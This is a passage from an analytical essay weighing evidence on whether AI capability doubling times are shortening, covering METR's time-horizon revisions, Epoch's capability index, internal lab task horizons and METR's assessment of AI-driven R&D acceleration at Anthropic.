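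Cunningham and Shetty also contrast two AI-assisted speedrun records, worth about 1.2% and 0.9%, with the 21% gain from the Muon optimiser. That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon dates from 2024, before the average gain per record fell to just over 1%. And if newer models can find harder improvements, tests of early 2026 agents can't show how much later ones could find. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns so far.

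Even a real acceleration could be brief if AI helps with only some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose two steps each use half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 55% of the original compute, and further improvements to that step can't bring it below 50%. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

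Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results quickly, such as in making models cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures. AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms to speed up algorithmic progress, not a matching rise in broader abilities. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency might therefore shorten for a while even if time horizons on messier work kept growing at their old pace.

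## Are measured AI doubling times lengthening now?

The main measures of AI capability show no lengthening of doubling times so far. Time horizon and the ECI both grew faster after early 2024 than before, and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI sped up in late 2025. The evidence for lengthening comes mostly from work that is hard to score automatically, where AI systems do much worse and their rate of progress is difficult to measure.

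### METR's doubling times

The seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 is an average over six years. METR's January 2026 revision left that average unchanged, but the doubling time over briefer, more recent periods is much shorter. The table gives the time-horizon doubling times from the revision, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| Models released | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
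|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as one would expect if growth had sped up. Time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and 17-fold with one of 89 days. The last row is the least reliable because METR had re-estimated only 14 models, and only 11 of those were the best available when they came out.

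The change of tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest.

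Fithian's easy range, between 2 and 30 minutes, doesn't explain the speed-up, because the faster growth came after models had passed it. On the revised suite, time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 5.7 months. Most of those doublings fell in the easy range. Time horizon then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the recent acceleration look stronger.

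Two models provide little evidence, however. The interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. At the extremes of these intervals, the doubling time over those nine months could have been anywhere from 2 to 13 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four other measures from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fitted the data nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up.

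If reasoning models caused a one-time speedup, it may wear off. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that time horizon would go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used so little of their compute. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% time horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. Nothing published since then shows such a slowdown in the 50% trend, but the period the prediction covers still has a year left.

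### Tasks that need judgement

The January suite had few tasks that the best models could not do, so METR needed harder ones. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from a broader set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Growth was still exponential on some capabilities.

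Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, and it is too coarse to yield a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

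Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm, so there is good reason to expect slower progress on them. The sceptics' strongest point is therefore that METR's doubling times describe the tasks on which developers can most easily train models.

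But worse performance doesn't by itself mean slower growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute time horizons. If the time horizon on messy work is one thirty-third of the benchmark figure and both double every four months, the horizon on messy work stays about 20 months behind.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's figure for the gap between benchmark extrapolations and OpenAI's internal work is 33. Naam also compared the companies' figures with an extrapolation for the best model available on 1 September 2026, which gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that the models could reliably handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

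Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam's 26.7 hours starts from ECI scores, not from a direct test, and it is beyond the 16 hours above which METR distrusts its own readings. Some may also come from tasks that no AI system could complete, for instance because it lacks access to the right files. Naam discusses this objection under the heading of impossible tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time:

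$$\frac{0.80}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.94$$

If about 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Models can do that only on very short tasks, so even this modest share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% time horizon. The doubling time is unaffected as long as the share stays constant, because on the S-shaped curve used to calculate time horizons, requiring 94% instead of 80% shortens every model's horizon by the same factor.

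Impossible tasks therefore can't explain why time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew slowly between June and October 2026. That slow growth is the best direct evidence that doubling times are longer than the benchmarks show. But it may partly be due to staff trusting better models with trickier jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement. Giving each new model the same set of internal tasks would remove that problem.

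### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a study inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

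The main measurement uses AECI, an internal index that Anthropic built from Epoch AI's code for the ECI. It adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

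If each doubling of time horizon takes the same number of index points, a 1.9-times faster rise in the index divides the doubling time by 1.9. The table starts from a hypothetical doubling time of four months.

| Estimate | Growth of the index, relative to before | A four-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.9 months |
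| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.1 months |
| Highest across analysis choices | 2.9 | 1.4 months |

Every estimate is above 1, so none of METR's analyses found a slowdown. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches $2^{0.8}$ and would leave a factor of about 1.15 to other causes. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure and that Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight. AI systems had not yet carried out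 major, high-impact training work on their own.

Growth in compute is the obvious rival explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that one strong result on agentic tasks might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which could not continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident this explanation is wrong for the acceleration at Anthropic.

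Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR saw private data, so its judgement deserves more weight than a guess from public benchmarks.

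Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI makes progress twice as fast as the earlier sustained pace. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so.

### A new acceleration or a late one

The speed-up for all developers is smaller, at 1.4-fold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the first explanation is right, part of the 1.9-fold speed-up is not real.

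The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration until late 2025, when theirs was about the same size. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did, which would explain its later acceleration without coding agents.

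This is a serious objection to treating the 1.9-fold figure as a measure of AI's help with research. It also fits the lower result for all developers, whose earlier trend already included OpenAI's faster pace. METR judged that causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. But its 80% estimate is for the acceleration in October 2026, a year later, and rests partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

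A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index gains 15 points a year, and one year a new, larger kind of model adds a one-time 6 points more. Progress is 1.4 times as fast as before when measured over that year alone, and 1.2 times as fast when measured over two years. The year after the jump, the index gains 15 points again, so progress seems to have slowed even though the underlying pace never changed.

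Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, may have produced such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone would allow this reading, but thinks that adding the unreleased models rules out a jump as the whole explanation. Adding them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. A lasting acceleration of about 1.6 would still shorten doubling times, but by less than METR's main estimate implies.

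### Steady on one scale, faster on another

Whether progress speeds up can depend on the scale even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that a model fails if it gets any step wrong, and that its success rate per step is *p*. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

Halving the error rate roughly doubles this number. The table shows a model whose success rate per step rises by 0.4 percentage points every year.

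| Year | Success rate per step | Steps in a task with 50% success | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 34 | |
| 1 | 98.4% | 43 | 25% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 57 | 34% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 86 | 50% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 173 | 100% |

The success rate rises in a straight line, while the length of tasks the agent can complete doubles faster and faster. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but it shows how a time horizon could accelerate without any change in the pace of research.

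The same thing can happen between the ECI and time horizon. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year but each doubling of time horizon starts to take three points instead of five, the doubling time falls from four months to 2.4.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. AI capability has no such scale. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumptions of its statistical model, much as the spacing of IQ scores does, and equal gains in IQ points need not be equal gains in intelligence.

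Lewis also questions whether the ECI and time horizon confirm each other. *General capability* suggests that a shared measurement flaw might explain why both trends steepened in 2024, because the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. That is possible, but the flaw would have to affect METR's task lengths and Epoch AI's benchmark scores in the same direction at about the same time. The arrival of reasoning models is a simpler explanation, and it predicts the jump that Epoch AI found.

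The choice of scale matters less for comparisons on a single index. METR's 1.9-fold figure compares earlier and later growth on AECI, so it doesn't depend on a conversion to time horizon. It could still mislead if points near the top of the index were easier to gain than points lower down.

### What faster progress leaves open

A shrinking doubling time contradicts the claim that AI progress is already slowing, but not forecasts that it will slow later. For example, rapid progress in 2026 is compatible with the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in which compute growth slows only after about 2028.

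Nor does it show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. The growth equation, $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, shows how much extra research could hide the effect. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year, and its growth rate then doubles smoothly over the next twelve months. Efficiency rises about 4.9-fold in that year. With λ = 1, research effort has to rise by a factor of

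$$2 \times 4.9^{\beta}$$

| Strength of diminishing returns (β) | Rise in research effort needed in that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.4-fold |
| 1 | 9.8-fold |

The acceleration is exactly the same in all three rows. Human staff could not grow tenfold in one year, but AI labour has been growing much faster than that at some companies, though from a low base.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if progress has sped up, either research effort grew faster or each unit of effort achieved more. Someone who believes AI caused most of the acceleration can still hold that ideas are getting harder to find. But someone who doubts AI's contribution has to accept that progress became easier for a while (Davidson gives reinforcement learning as an example), and so can't easily claim that returns to research fell throughout this period.

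Davidson also thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, which holds that more labour achieves little without more experiments. That inference is no more reliable than METR's 80% guess. Experiments could also still become a bottleneck later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip.

METR's team saw data on training compute, staff and AI use at Anthropic, as well as the company's benchmark scores. With comparable figures for several years, researchers could estimate whether effort had risen twofold, fourfold or tenfold while progress doubled, and therefore which row of the table is most accurate.
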